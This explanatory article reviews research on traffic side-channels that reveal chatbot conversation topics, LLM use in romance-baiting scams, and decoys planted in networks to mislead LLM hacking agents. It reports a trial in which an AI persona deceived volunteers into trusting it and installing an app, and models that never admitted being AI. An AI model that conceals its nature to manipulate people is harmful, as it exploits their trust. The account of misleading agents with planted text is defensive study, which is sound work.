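The 2024 fixes did not cover every way of accessing the models. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models through their providers' streaming interfaces and found that most still leaked a good deal of information. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of encrypted messages to detect whether a user had asked about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, but did not try to recover any text. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used them for testing.

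They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score a little under 50% in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or report scores above 98% for all 17, but their table shows only 13 models at 98% or higher. Google's and Amazon's models leaked least, with scores between 71% and 84%.

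Real surveillance would be harder, because few conversations concern any one topic. Microsoft illustrated this with an eavesdropper who monitors 10,000 conversations, of which one is about money laundering. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that a classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms at all. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the arithmetic shows how far it stretches. Their figures fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among those would mean about 4.27 in 10,000, and if the classifier caught half of the target conversations, its precision would be

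0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

That is exactly the precision they list for four of the models at 50% recall. A single error separates 100% from 10.5%, so a test of this size can't show that an eavesdropper would get no false alarms in 10,000 conversations. The choice of topic also helped the classifiers, because most of the 100 questions are rewordings of "Is money laundering illegal?" and are likely to get much the same answer. Conversations about a topic such as political dissent vary far more.

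McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which resembles Cloudflare's, adds random characters in a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the padding is on by default, but customers who trust the network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

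### Leaks that padding does not stop

Random padding disguises the size of a message but not when it arrives. With padding, the AUPRC for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Grouping tokens in fives and inserting dummy messages gave similarly small reductions on OpenAI's version of the model, although grouping worked much better on most other models. Microsoft nevertheless considers its padding good enough to remove the practical risk. Both can be true because nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering, a topic that would be much rarer in real traffic. In the main experiment, the same Microsoft model scored 93.4% without padding, yet the projected precision was only 2.3% for an eavesdropper who wanted to catch one target conversation in ten. But McDonald and Bar Or found that classifiers improved with more training data, so an eavesdropper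 who spent longer collecting it might do better than they did.

Padding by the model's provider doesn't protect every user either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's own chatbots now padded and grouped their messages. But many medical and legal assistants are separate products that call one of these companies' models and pass the reply on to the user. If the assistant passes on one token at a time without padding, the leak reappears between the assistant and the user. The researchers built a chatbot of this kind with GPT-4o, and a classifier picked the right topic out of ten for 92% of medical conversations and 89% of legal ones.

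They then had language models rebuild whole conversations, including the user's question, which Weiss and colleagues had not tried to reconstruct directly. They report recovering about 70% of the information on average. Their eavesdropper needs access to the same application to collect sample conversations and their traffic beforehand, which is realistic for a colleague who uses the same product. The narrow subject matter of such an assistant also makes guessing easier.

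Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) expanded what an observer can infer in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and used packet sizes and timing to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as coding or mathematics, with 76.7% accuracy. Guessing among the six types would give about 17%. They also inferred the task that a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. However, they ran openly available models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts, so the results don't measure how well the commercial fixes work.

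Employers could use the same signals to find AI agents that staff run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) discusses this use and cites the 2024 attack as part of the evidence that it is possible in principle. The paper lists drawbacks that also apply to eavesdropping: the method requires a position on the network and a trained classifier for each provider, and it gives only a probable answer.

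A complete defence would have to hide timing as well as size, for example by sending messages of equal length at a constant rate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that one strong defence of this kind, Tamaraw, added 78% to delays and 135% to bandwidth for web browsing on the anonymity network Tor, and that lighter defences still let recent attacks identify traffic with over 90% accuracy. Chatbot providers would face a similar trade-off, since they stream replies to avoid delay. Users can avoid the token-by-token leak by turning streaming off where a service allows it, but they then have to wait for the whole reply.

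## Language models as scammers and intruders, and the turn to AI safety

In two papers from 2025, Mirsky and his colleagues studied scammers who use language models to befriend their victims by text message, and intruders who send AI agents into computer networks.

### Inside the scam compounds

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds emotional trust over weeks of messages, then presses the victim to invest in a fake platform. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do much of the work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how far language models had taken over this work and whether a model could win a stranger's trust. Gressel, the lab's main partner outside Israel, led the study with Mirsky.

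Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them after being trafficked, and 30 had held other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts, staffing figures and survivors' sketches of the floor plan. They found that 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, working largely from scripts. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered money and took over each victim when it was time to ask for an investment.

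The paper's abstract gives the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division. The split itself is probably common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described handing victims over this way.

From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so we can't infer from this what share of all compounds use it. None reported that a model ran a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. They explained that trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access. Gressel and colleagues describe full automation as inevitable, yet they expect senior staff to keep handling the money. Their evidence better supports the narrower forecast that models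 will take over more of the conversation.

### The week-long trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the trust-building by asking volunteers to text two partners over WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a made-up life story and a memory of earlier days' chats. The other was a university staff member with six hours of training. Both followed the same general plan, drawn from scammers' playbooks, and kept the conversation platonic.

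Twenty-two people finished the trial and rated each partner on three standard questionnaires, adapted for online chat. The questions covered reliability, emotional trust, trust in online communication and the feeling of connection. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall score and compared the partners with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two scores that each participant gave:

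t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of participants. The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 0.7% of such trials. For 22 people, this p-value implies a t of about 3, and so an average difference of about 0.64 standard deviations. The model's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

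On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, which is about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value for it. The usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, McNemar's, counts only the people who agreed to one request and not the other. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, six people remain, all in the model's favour:

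p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

If just one of the four complied only with the human, the split becomes seven to one:

p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.07

The result is therefore significant only if nobody complied with the human but not the model. Some of the gap may also be due to the apps, because the human recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app that its persona had mentioned two days earlier.

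Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several described it as a good listener. It could reply throughout the day, whereas the human partners were chatting as part of their jobs. The trial can't show whether participants wrote more to the model because of its warmth or its availability, but a scammer would benefit from both.

#### From an app to a victim's savings

The trial differed greatly from a real scam. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave participants a reason to trust them and to treat the request as part of the research. People also give up almost nothing by installing an app, while a scam victim may send a stranger their life savings. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would lose money.

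Gressel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their sample was small and came mainly from university circles, the trial lasted a week instead of months, and participants had agreed to keep talking, so the trial couldn't show how many people would ignore a stranger's first message. They argue that their participants were probably harder to deceive than typical victims because they knew more about technology. That is plausible, but it doesn't offset the trust people place in a university study. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest. If all ten count as not complying, the compliance rates fall to 31% and 12.5%.

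The human partners were not experienced scammers either. The researchers note that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so the model's lead over them might be smaller or disappear. In their conclusion, they write only that models "may match humans in building emotional trust", which is more cautious than the abstract and fits the evidence better.

After the trial, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. The question was also much easier than the one a victim faces, because participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. Some had become suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them accepted the model's excuses.

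An ethics board approved the deception as carrying minimal risk. Participants consented to having their chats logged and could leave at any time. The researchers screened them for distress, limited the chats to text, set up automatic alerts and checked the messages twice a day. At the end they explained the deception and offered to delete the data. They report no harm, although one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." For the interviews, they worked with anti-trafficking organisations, made no recordings and spoke only to people who were physically safe. They have not released the agent's code, and they warned Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025.

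#### Why the filters missed the scams

Gressel and colleagues also tested three moderation tools, which developers use to catch harmful messages. Because they could not ethically send real dialogues to outside companies, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues that stopped before any demand for money. Three experts checked 40% of them for realism.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
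|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper nevertheless reports 0% detection of romance-baiting, because the researchers judged all those flags to be false alarms. OpenAI's tool, for example, had labelled a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The tools look for things such as abuse, threats and signs of crime, but a scammer who is still winning a victim's trust sends kind messages that contain none of these. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they are openly threatening.

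OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues but only one of 250 ordinary chats, so even the mistaken flags may be informative. However, length could explain the difference if the ordinary chats were shorter, since one flagged message was enough to flag a whole dialogue.

In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were given the trial's persona, and none of their replies to 300 direct questions disclosed that they were AI. Gressel and colleagues recommend stronger disclosure rules and filters that track whole conversations. They also suggest that users ask a suspicious contact to do a task that machines do badly, as Deepfake CAPTCHA does for phone calls.

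### Defending networks against AI intruders

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) try to use the weaknesses of language models against attackers who rely on these models. An LLM agent that breaks into a network chooses its next step based on the text it finds there, such as file names, logs and web pages. The defender controls that text and can plant false information where it won't disturb ordinary users. Cloaks hide valuable targets, honey exposes the agent, and traps stall or stop it. The abstract mentions 6 strategies and 15 techniques, but the paper calls the six "tactics" and groups them under the three strategies in the title.

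Some of the techniques are very simple. When a planted line stated that a machine had no vulnerabilities, the agent reported finding none. Another agent followed three files that pointed to each other in a loop, and after eight rounds it began inventing passwords. Agents also followed a link whose address included the words "this is a trap". A skilled human would probably avoid such a link, so a visit suggests that the intruder is a machine.

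The researchers tested most of the techniques one at a time on three attack programs, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. They ran the programs with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They combined 249 planted messages with 17 places to put them, making 4,233 test items. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models. For misinformation, success meant the false claim entered the agent's notes, which is easier to achieve than stopping an attack.

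A network can hold many traps, however. If each works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n traps works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built an agent that combined several ways of recognising traps. It fell for 14.19% of them and rejected a quarter of the harmless information it read. If the traps are independent, its chance of falling for at least one in ten is 1 − 0.8581¹⁰, or 78%. That assumption may not hold, since an agent that recognises one trap may well recognise similar ones. Another agent, which had instructions to avoid the traps, fell for about 1% but rejected 94% of harmless information, which would make it nearly useless as an intruder.

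#### The 11 machines

The full test used 11 practice machines with deliberate security flaws. PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted items in place. It found a way in on 19 of 33 attempts without the defence and on none with it, which is the basis for the reported 100% success.

That is a large effect, but the attacker was weak. Without the defence, it managed every stage of the break-in at least once on only five of the 11 machines, so the defence had no complete break-in to prevent on the other six. The attacker made no progress on the two hardest machines. The test did not include the other three models and two attack programs.

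### Results with the agents of 2026

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected their approach to last because it exploits basic features of language models. The public release of *Cloak, Honey, Trap* includes the tool and all 11 machines, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with the stronger agents of 2026. In the nearest equivalent, a comparison in *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed tricks, covering the same six tactics, around 15 vulnerable web applications. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, running in a newer version of PentestGPT. With three tries each, they succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, whether or not the tricks were present.

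The agents ignored six of the tricks as irrelevant to their task and dropped five others after one or two checks. With the remaining two, they continued an attack they had already confirmed. The targets differed from the lab's machines, and the researchers chose the tricks as a baseline for their own system, which generates new decoys as the agent explores. Still, the identical totals are strong evidence that fixed tricks no longer stop capable agents. They also undermine the independence assumption, because using all 13 tricks together worked no better than using none.

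Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) found something similar in *AgentTrap* with eight attack programs and one web application, although their fixed decoy was simpler than the lab's toolkit. The decoy lowered the success rate only for PentestGPT, and that could be chance because there were only three runs per setting. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* by planning decoys for each application and moving any visitor who fell for one to an isolated copy of the application.

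| Successful attacks | No defence | Fixed decoys alone | The study's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSnare*, four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| *AgentTrap*, eight attack programs | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | not tested | 5 of 40 |

Deception therefore still works on some strong agents, but it needs to fit the application or respond to what the agent does. Roh and colleagues developed their defence on the same 40 tasks, which may make the result for Opus look better than it is. However, another attack program's successes fell from 15 to none on 20 new tasks.

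The use of bait may prove the most durable part of the lab's approach. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model stole protected records in all 20 sessions when the server leaked a real key. Closing the leak stopped every theft. Leaking a fake key instead prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions and cut off its access. In a separate run, a legitimate AI agent also took the fake key, so defenders can't assume that everything that takes the bait is hostile.

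### The turn to AI safety

Both 2025 papers are about people misusing models, while Mirsky's newer project also covers what a highly capable system might do on its own. His European Research Council grant provides 1.5 million euros for the project over five years, and the romance-baiting study also acknowledges support from the grant. In Ben-Gurion University's announcement, Mirsky says the aim is "to make future Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) systems safe and trustworthy". By AGI he means AI with human-level abilities to learn, reason and adapt across many fields. He says the research will anticipate the risks of such systems so that they benefit society "without causing unintended harm".

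The project summary on CORDIS, *Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence*, argues that present safeguards are only a first line of defence and will not be enough for AGI. It describes AGI's arrival as "imminent" and calls for stronger protections to be ready beforehand. These are the premises of a funding proposal, and the summary gives no date or forecast to support them.

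*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-wrote, proposes monitoring language models with readable rules that organisations can share. The lab has also found that language models can be misled when they review code.

Mirsky's published remarks on AGI are brief, and his papers deal mostly with specific misuses. In the romance-baiting study, for instance, he and his co-authors call automated scam agents "a severe threat to society".
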